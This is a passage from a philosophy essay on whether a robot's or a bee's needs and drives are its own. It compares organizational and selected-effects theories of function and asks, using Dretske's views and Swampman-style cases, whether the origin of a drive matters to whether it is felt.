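The charging robot meets only half of the central requirement. Docking provides the charge that runs its gauge, controller and motors, and these let it dock again, so the process sustains itself as a flame does. But the robot didn't make these parts and can't repair them, so a technician has to replace a worn gauge. The parts also persist without charge, so a robot left in a cupboard with a flat battery is still there a year later.

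Stibel (2026), in *From chemistry to cognition*, considers nearly this case, a robot that must dock or stop working. Stibel accepts that the robot's dependence on power is physical but says it lacks "reciprocity", because others supply its controllers, sensors and repairs. The swamp robot also lacks reciprocity. Organizational theory therefore distinguishes the swamp bee from the swamp robot without reference to anyone's purposes, because the bee's body soon begins to remake her hunger loop, whereas the robot never remakes its gauge.

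Suppose the engineer adds an arm and a cupboard of spare parts so that the robot can replace a worn gauge. The robot now maintains its charging drive but still doesn't produce the parts. If maintenance is enough for the second condition, the drive qualifies until the spare parts run out. A theorist who wants to include the new swamp bee but exclude this robot could say that the bee can already make replacements, whereas the robot can only fit them.

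The engineer could then give the robot a printer that makes every part it needs from plastic and metal powder, including parts for the arm and the printer itself. Charging powers the repairs, the repairs keep the gauge and motors working, and the gauge and motors get the robot to its dock. Once the robot has remade its parts, its charging drive meets all three conditions. The robot still depends on outside supplies of powder and electricity, but a bee depends on flowers, and Mossio and colleagues stress that a system can maintain itself while depending on its surroundings.

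Self-repair also gives the drive a standard that may differ from the engineer's. Suppose the robot needs at least 20% charge to finish an ordinary repair and get back to the dock. The engineer's target of 60% is well above that. If she lowers the target to 10%, the drive will meet her target but fail by the standard of upkeep, because repairs will stop halfway and the robot will gradually wear out.

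She can change the target by typing a number, but she can't change the 20% that way, because it depends on how much power the arm uses and how far away the dock is. She did design the arm, and a lighter one might bring the figure down to 15%, so she is a cause of the requirement. But her wanting it is not what makes it a requirement, since it would remain if she forgot about the robot or had hoped the robot would wear out. The requirement is therefore the robot's own in upkeep and, in the sense used here, in source as well.

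A robot that can print only its wheels meets the second condition only in part, for its wheels but not for its gauge. That seems acceptable, since making oneself can be a matter of degree, but it means that no single improvement turns a borrowed need into the robot's own.

### Ovaries, stings and colonies

A queen bee's ovaries are an obvious difficulty for organizational theory, because they surely have a function, yet the eggs they produce do nothing to maintain her body. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function with respect to the individual. They suggest that such traits have functions in a larger self-maintaining system of many individuals that lasts through the generations. The individuals maintain this system, and it produces new individuals. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. *Biological Organization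 and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) then defended a single organizational account for functions within and across generations.

This reply fits a honeybee colony especially well. The colony raises workers, whose stings protect the brood and food stores that the colony needs to raise more workers. The sting therefore has a function in the colony, though stinging may destroy the worker's own organization.

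The bee's hunger has a function in both the colony and her own body. It keeps one of the colony's foragers flying, and it keeps her body supplied with the energy to maintain itself. Organizational theory gives the bee a standard of her own, because her body has to maintain itself whether or not the colony gains from it. She seemed to lack such a standard earlier, when the colony was treated as the organism.

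That maintaining herself is good for the bee is a further claim. Christensen and Bickhard reach it quickly because they use "useful" for whatever contributes to a system's autonomy. Someone could agree that sugar keeps the bee going and still ask why keeping going should be the measure of how well she is doing, since a long life can go badly. The theory is easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that her body sets a standard that hunger can meet or fail to meet.

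### Whether the theory counts too much

A theory that relies on circular causes may imply that functions are everywhere, even in the water cycle. Mossio and colleagues reply that the water cycle, like a flame or a hurricane, doesn't produce distinct parts with distinct jobs. Their minimum requirement for functions is still fairly low. A group of chemicals that only makes copies of itself has no functional parts, but if some of the chemicals began to make a membrane that kept raw materials inside, both the chemicals and the membrane would have functions.

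That reply rules out functions for flames, but not norms. Mossio and colleagues say that closure alone gives a system a standard, because the system must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. A candle flame going out in a draught would then be failing by its own standard. This is hard to believe, and it revives Davies's doubt that a process can set a standard for something just by preserving it. Organizational theorists would do better to require distinct parts for norms as well as for functions. Christensen and Bickhard come closer to this, because they emphasize that a cell has internal machinery for converting energy and responding flexibly to disturbances.

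They also count species and cities as autonomous systems. A city replaces its pipes and trains new plumbers, so it may be right to say that it needs water to continue. But if that is enough to make the need the city's own, then having needs of one's own is not evidence of a mind.

Another problem is where to draw the boundaries of the system. Mossio and colleagues allow that the heart's sound has a secondary function, because doctors use it to keep people alive, and that a nose has one when it supports glasses. By this reasoning, if an experimenter feeds and houses a bee because hunger makes the bee easy to train, being trainable could be a function of the bee's hunger, whereas on the selected-effects theory it is only an accident.

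The ordinary charging robot might also qualify in this way. It stays charged and cleans the floor, which helps its owners run their household, and they have it repaired so that it can continue. But the robot and its owners then maintain the charging drive together, which is a reason to attribute the need to the household they form and not to the robot. The robot that prints its own parts doesn't depend on owners in this way.

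### How much history remains

Organizational theory is meant to identify functions from a system's present state, but a snapshot of the bee wouldn't show whether her body had made her hunger loop, or that the loop is still there because of earlier meals, since both facts concern the past. Christensen and Bickhard object that, under the selected-effects theory, an exact double could lack functions even though it would work in the same way. On the strict reading of the second condition, organizational theory has the same consequence for the swamp bee until she has remade enough of her hunger loop.

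Defenders can accept this, because self-maintenance is a process and processes take time. They only have to avoid making needs depend on distant ancestors, and the relevant past here is the bee's own life, or a few days of it.

Reproductive traits are a problem for organizational theory because their functions may depend on ancestors. A salmon that dies after spawning has ovaries because earlier salmon had ovaries that produced eggs. If this is how the larger system maintains ovaries, their function depends on what ovaries did in previous generations, and the theory comes close to Buller's weak version of the selected-effects theory. The problem doesn't arise for the honeybee queen, because some of her eggs become workers that feed her and keep her ovaries supplied during her own lifetime. The salmon's offspring do not maintain her ovaries in this way. Organizational theory therefore has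 a good claim to explain hunger without appealing to ancestors, but its claim to explain reproduction that way is weaker.

### Whether a machine can own its stakes

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, hold that machines have only extrinsic purposes, which come from outside their organization, whereas organisms set their own goals. In their view, an organism's most basic norm is to do what keeps it alive, and this norm arises because the organism makes itself. They add that real motivation can come only from being fragile and mortal.

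These are reasons to exclude the charging robot, which Stibel would also exclude. The disagreement is about whether engineers could build a system that these reasons don't exclude. For Stibel, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its stakes. An engineered system can own them if its continued operation physically depends on conditions it regulates and it also maintains the processes that do the regulating.

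Stibel applies this strictly. A language-model agent with a fixed computing budget has to decide how to spend it, but people track the budget and can reset it, and the agent doesn't regulate anything that keeps it in existence. A self-driving car balances conflicting demands, but it does so for its passengers. Programs that earn rewards by keeping an internal variable near its set point come closer, but people still set, read and reset the variable. Solms's artificial agent would presumably fail for the same reason.

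The robot that prints its own parts is a better candidate. Jaeger and colleagues use "machine" for the physical implementation of an algorithm, and they argue that an algorithm can deal only with problems its rules already define, while an organism has to work out what is relevant in a world nobody has defined for it. This may be a good reason to doubt that a program could keep such a robot going for long in unfamiliar surroundings. But if the robot did keep remaking itself, then even if we called it a machine, its need for power would come from its own organization, which is where they say an organism's norms come from.

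López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, take a similar position. They agree that a thermostat's purpose usually comes from its user and that a cell's does not, but they deny that this contrast alone separates every organism from every possible machine. Organizational theory supports them and Stibel, because its conditions concern whether a system now makes and maintains its own parts. Those conditions would exclude a bee that relied on technicians for every new protein, and include a bee that a chemist had built from scratch.

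Man and Damasio's proposal for soft, vulnerable robots addresses Jaeger and colleagues' other requirement, fragility. Such a robot would help preserve its body by regulating its own condition. If its skin dried out and split whenever it ran short of power, a flat battery would damage it, much as running out of sugar damages a bee.

Fragility isn't enough to ground a need, since a soap bubble is fragile but does nothing to maintain itself. If technicians patched every split in a soft robot's skin, the robot would have something to lose but would depend on them to preserve it. A steel robot that could print all its parts would be able to maintain itself, but if those parts hardly ever wore out, it could neglect its repairs for years without harm. A soft robot that used its own power to regrow its skin, sensors and controller would be both fragile and self-maintaining, and it would have to keep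 charging to go on existing.

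## Does the origin of a drive matter to whether it is felt?

A robot that has to keep charging in order to exist has a need, but it may not feel anything when its charge runs low. An oak needs water too, and few people think it gets thirsty. Anyone who credits insects with felt hunger but denies robots anything similar therefore needs a link between needs and feelings. The most direct argument finds the link in norms:

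1. A system can feel a drive only if the drive has a standard of success that is the system's own.
2. Only natural selection can supply such a standard.
3. Natural selection did not shape robots.
4. Therefore, robots do not feel their drives.

Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that bees feel hungry, because an oak's roots also have selected functions. The case for bees would still need other support, such as Klein and Barron's evidence about the insect brain. The argument would only answer Adamo's point that similar evidence seems to apply to some robots.

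The claim about robots is true of robots with fixed programs, but trained and evolved machines have selection histories of a sort. So even if norms and selection mattered to feeling in the way the argument requires, it would not exclude every robot.

### Why a feeling might need a standard

A theory of experience may not need to mention norms, but the best reason to include them comes from what hunger is like. A fuel gauge can show that a tank is nearly empty without showing that this is bad. To a hungry person, going without food seems bad for her and eating seems good for her. If feelings present things as good or bad for whoever has them, perhaps only something that can fare well or badly can have feelings, which would rule out a robot with nothing to gain or lose.

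Henry Moss's *Genes, affect, and reason* (2016) discusses Ezequiel Di Paolo's work on robots modelled on organisms. Di Paolo calls survival the "mother value of all values". In his view, organisms develop habits and preferences that help them survive, and these grow into a whole way of life with its own goals and interests.

This line of thought supports the first premise only if "own" refers to benefit or upkeep, but the second premise is plausible only if "own" refers to source. If a felt drive has to present what is good for the subject, selection supplies the wrong standard. For example, a stingless bee's refusal to let go of an intruder can meet the standard that selection set and still kill her.

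Feelings can also be mistaken. A smoker's craving makes a cigarette seem good for her when it isn't. Perhaps a robot could feel as if charging were good for it even though nothing was good for it. A defender of the first premise could reply that a feeling can be mistaken only if there is something it is supposed to get right, but that gives us a standard for the feeling's accuracy, not for the robot's welfare.

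Functionalists can reject the demand for a standard because they hold that what a state does now is enough to make it a feeling. Hunger takes over an animal's attention, makes food attractive, competes with thirst and helps the animal learn where to return for food. On this view, if a state in a robot did all of this with charge in place of food, the robot would feel something like hunger, regardless of who or what had set its target.

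Moss describes a functional approach by the roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks, who designed artificial emotions for a social robot called Kismet. The emotions direct Kismet's attention to what matters and mark events as desirable or undesirable. Breazeal and Brooks don't think these emotions are indistinguishable from an animal's, but they deny that the emotions are fake, because they help the robot cope with an unpredictable world. This argument concerns the emotions' usefulness rather than whether Kismet feels them. Brooks went further in a 2002 book, saying he saw no reason in principle why a machine of silicon and steel could not have genuine emotions and consciousness.

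Edelman, Moyal and Fekete (2016), in *To bee or not to bee?*, favour theories that explain experience by a system's computations and depend little on what the system is made of. They insist that consciousness must be intrinsic to a system, meaning only that it can't depend on what an outside observer attributes to the system. This doesn't require the system to have a norm of its own. A robot's internal activity is as independent of observers as a bee's, even if an engineer arranged it.

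### Whether function reveals experience

Cruse and Schilling doubt that we can infer experience from function at all. Their controller for a six-legged robot, reaCog, draws on studies of insects. It can choose actions, navigate and learn, and it has a model of its own body. It can also plan ahead and invent new solutions, which nobody has yet found in insects. Cruse and Schilling argue that reaCog should have subjective experience by Barron and Klein's standard. The case for reaCog would even be stronger than the case for a bee, since Cruse and Schilling see no evidence that insects integrate information in the way the standard requires.

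reaCog's designers conclude that it has some access consciousness, meaning roughly that information is available to guide whatever it does. They don't conclude that it feels anything, because nobody knows which neural activity produces feeling. Each of us can be sure only of our own experience. We can reasonably infer that other people have experiences too because they have the same kind of brain, but this inference gets weaker the less a brain resembles ours.

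An experiment from 1962 shows that the problem arises even in humans. Participants learned to press a button when a single square appeared on a screen, but not when two squares appeared on either side of its position. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the two squares for longer. Participants reported seeing only the two squares, yet they pressed the button, so the single square had triggered the learned response without their experiencing it.

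This shows that a brain can carry out a trained response without experiencing what triggered it, but not that two brains could work in exactly the same way and differ in what they feel. Cruse and Schilling suggest that experience takes more time and that competing memories control it. If so, the brain processes a square differently depending on whether it experiences it, and a functionalist can say that pressing the button was the wrong function to look at.

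A participant in the experiment has the same ancestors whether or not she sees the square, so selection can't explain why she experiences some things and not others. Selection could still be necessary for her to have any experiences at all, which is roughly what Dretske believed.

### Dretske on history and experience

In Dretske's theory, an experience represents things as having certain properties, and those properties completely determine what the experience is like. Representing something takes more than correlating with it. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, uses Dretske's example of a thermometer that stays below 0°C long enough to indicate that sweater sales will rise. It still represents only the temperature, because that is what it is for. A speedometer that reads 50 when a car is doing 60 is wrong only because it is supposed to indicate speed. The theory therefore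 involves norms, because a representation must be able to be wrong.

Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, distinguishes conventional representations from natural ones. Gauges, words and pictures are conventional because their meaning depends on people's purposes and can change when people use them differently. Experiences can't get their power to represent from anyone who already has purposes, so they must be natural representations. Dretske counts simple animals among the creatures that have experiences. Birds, bees and human infants experience movement without having a concept of it, and we can describe them as hungry even if they can't describe themselves that way.

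This supports the argument that robots can't feel their needs. A bee's hunger could represent low sugar because selection gave it the function of indicating low sugar. The robot's gauge represents low charge only because an engineer wanted it to, so its representation is conventional and can't be an experience.

Learning doesn't easily change this. Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* that Dretske bases experience on functions a species inherits from evolution, and thought on functions an individual acquires by learning. An experience might represent something the way a speedometer with a blank dial represents speed, and learning is like adding the numbers. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same visual experience as an adult but hasn't learned to think of it as a tree. On this theory, a robot that had learned to recognize its dock might have something like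 a thought about the dock without any experience of it, because engineers gave its camera its function.

Dretske's theory is less helpful in explaining why hunger feels bad. He imagines a parasite that attaches to a host only when the host's surface is very close to 18°C. On his account, the parasite experiences the host simply as being at 18°C, so anyone who knows what that temperature is knows what the parasite's experience is like. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows what low blood sugar is would know what a bee's hunger is like, but this seems to leave out the unpleasantness of hunger.

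McIntyre objects that the same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, so how it feels must depend on more than its temperature. Hunger raises a similar problem, since the same shortage of food might feel quite pleasant before a feast and miserable in a famine. Dretske could answer that the two experiences also represent something else. He gives this reply to explain how seeing that something is overhead differs from hearing it, since the sound also has a loudness. The miserable hunger might then represent the shortage as a threat, but Dretske would need to show that selection also gave it the function of indicating threats.

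Dretske ties experience to history and accepts the consequences. In a 1995 passage that McIntyre quotes, he supposes that two heads contain physically indistinguishable brains with different histories, so that "one is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not." Peters notes that Dretske is willing to deny that Swampman is conscious, and that the philosopher Michael Tye initially disagreed but later adopted Dretske's view. On this view, the chance-made bee would search for clover without feeling hungry.

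Some philosophers have taken this to mean that experience isn't physical. Dretske replies that indistinguishable photographs can be of different twins, and nobody thinks this makes photographs mysterious. A photograph's subject depends on how the photograph came about, which is also a physical fact. He concedes that many people find such a view harder to accept for experience than for belief, and leaves them to judge for themselves.

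### Can the past make a difference now?

The photographs show that the view is consistent with physics, but they also illustrate its flaw. A photograph burns the same way whichever twin it shows. If a hive bee and her chance-made copy start from the same spot in the same state, the same signals will pass through their brains and they will fly to the same flower. If only the hive bee feels hungry, her feeling seems to do nothing to get her there.

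Peters extends this objection from causal idleness beyond the lightning case to the first animal with any new mental state, who would have lacked the conscious experience her offspring had, although they behaved alike. Yet people surely pull their hands off a hot plate because it hurts. If consciousness made no difference to behaviour, it couldn't have improved an animal's chances of survival, and it would be unclear why it evolved.

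It is a little hasty to infer that consciousness has no effects from the fact that the unconscious animal behaves in the same way. A footprint in mud collects rainwater, and so does a dent of the same shape made by a falling branch. Only the first is a footprint, because of its history, but it would be wrong to conclude that footprints can't collect water. Similarly, the hive bee's felt hunger could cause her flight even though unfelt hunger causes the same flight in her copy.

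A footprint collects water because of its shape, and it doesn't matter that a foot made it. If a state is felt because of its history, just as a hollow is a footprint because a foot made it, then the physical state behind the bee's hunger sends her to the flower, and the fact that she feels it adds nothing. That is very hard to believe about pain, because the hurting itself seems to make us pull away. History does explain why low sugar leads to foraging, as a supporter of Dretske could point out, but this only gives hunger in earlier bees a role in building this one. Her present feeling still has no effect on what she does.

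The objection is much less of a problem for selected-effects theories of function. Hunger can push a bee towards a flower whether or not it has a function, so the function itself doesn't need to cause the behaviour. A selected-effects theorist can accept that functions don't cause behaviour, but can't comfortably say the same of feelings.

Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, separates what a state represents from whether it is felt. He describes conscious states as "here-and-now, concrete facts with causes and effects", and argues that such a fact can't consist in a relation to a property that nothing present has, such as the yellowness of a hallucinated lemon. This argument doesn't directly rule out that feeling depends on a history of selection, because ancestors are concrete. But his own view rules this out too, because it makes experiences intrinsic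 states that aren't essentially related to anything else. An experience represents the world only in the way that the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris" does, since the same marks could have meant something different or nothing. Papineau can therefore deny that Swampman, who has no evolutionary history, represents anything without denying that he feels anything.

*Consciousness and Its Discontents* supports a similar separation with the example of a brain in a vat. The vat brain's states have different causes from those of a brain in a body, so they may represent different things, but the paper holds that the two brains would have the same experiences. This claim rests on intuition, and someone who accepts Dretske's verdict on Swampman could reject it for a brain with no suitable history.

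Basing feeling on present benefit instead of past selection doesn't automatically solve the problem. Tye once proposed that a creature without a history could have states that represent whatever they track while it is functioning well in its surroundings. Peters imagines an animal with a state that makes her avoid harmless slithery creatures. Avoiding them only wastes her energy, so on Tye's proposal the state presumably represents nothing and isn't conscious. Then the creatures develop a disease that would kill her. Avoiding them is now useful, so the state would become conscious, and it would stop being conscious if the creatures were cured, even though nothing inside her changes in either case.

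A norm of upkeep faces the same difficulty if it depends on the surroundings. If somebody poisoned all the nectar in a meadow, a bee's hunger would no longer help to keep her alive, but she would be unlikely to stop feeling hungry before taking a sip. Her feeling more plausibly depends on what is happening in her body and brain.

### A dilemma about the accidental bee

If robots lack feelings because selection didn't shape them, then a bee that formed by chance lacks feelings too. Anyone who thinks this bee feels hungry but a robot doesn't must find a difference in what the two are like now, apart from their origins.

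A follower of Dretske will deny that the accidental bee has feelings. This is consistent, but the same reasoning applies beyond imaginary accidents. If engineers built a living honeybee from bottled chemicals, her states would get their functions from the engineers' purposes, as a gauge's do. Dretske would presumably have to deny that she felt hungry, at least at first. He would also have to deny any new kind of feeling to the first animal that had it.

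As a compromise, *Teleosemantics and Swampman* argues that Swampman has perceptions, beliefs and desires because his states play the right causal roles, but that these states aren't strictly true or false of anything. The accidental bee could likewise have a hunger that isn't definitely about sugar. A theorist can then keep selection as the source of what mental states are about, but must accept that a creature can have a drive without a historical norm. If the bee can also feel that drive, the first premise of the argument against robots is false.

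One could also say that selection is enough for a norm but not necessary. The accidental bee's norm might come from the way her body maintains itself. But this view gives up the second premise, and a robot that made and repaired its own parts could then have a norm too.

### Present differences between the bee and the robot

Apart from their origins, a bee and an ordinary charging robot differ in many ways now. For example, the bee rebuilds her own body and the robot does not. But an oak rebuilds itself too, so anyone who ties feeling to self-maintenance would have to explain why it leads to feeling in a bee and not in a tree. Klein and Barron's transformation, π, which puts possible actions into a common format, is more obviously connected with having a point of view. Oaks presumably lack it, and room-cleaning robots probably lack it too, but an engineer could build a robot that has it.

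Edelman and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that continuous processes may have a special status that digital ones lack. This would count against a robot with a digital controller, whether an engineer wrote its program or the program evolved in a warehouse full of robots, but not against one with a suitable analogue controller. It would apply equally to the accidental bee and the hive bee.

Moss argues that evolved feelings won't transfer to robots. Robots may "worry" about a low battery, but most human social emotions are tied to courtship, status and raising children, which robots don't have. Evolved drives also serve reproduction, even when this kills the animal, as when some male spiders are eaten by their mates. An engineer who copies only the drives that keep an individual going will therefore leave out much of what shaped human feeling.

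Moss's best example is disgust. Breazeal and Brooks treat it as a reaction against something unwanted, which their robot Kismet could show by signalling rejection. Human disgust evolved to stop people from swallowing things like faeces and rotting flesh, and it involves nausea and gagging. Kismet has no digestive system. If its job were to clear up animal waste, it would have to approach the waste, and its designers would call its state "interest". Moss concludes that calling any such state disgust is arbitrary and misleading.

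Moss is right that the label suggests more than the robot has. But Kismet lacks the gut, hormones and nerves that make a person feel sick. An accidental copy of a person would have them and could presumably gag at rotting meat. Evolution explains why people have these parts, but on Moss's own account of disgust, the reaction depends on the parts. His argument about disgust is therefore a reason to look at present bodies, even though he presents it as an argument about genes and evolution.

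It is also mainly an argument that robots won't feel as humans do. Edelman and colleagues point out that feeling differently from humans need not mean feeling less. A robot's low-charge state could be unlike any human emotion and still feel like something. Moss would deny this, since he thinks artificial affect is affect "in name only", but the lack of a gut doesn't show that a robot has no feelings.

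Someone who wants to include insects also can't demand too close a match with human bodies. A worker bee doesn't court a mate, and her hunger needn't involve anything like a hungry person's hollow stomach or bad temper. If hunger has to feel human to count as a feeling, the bee may be excluded along with the robot.
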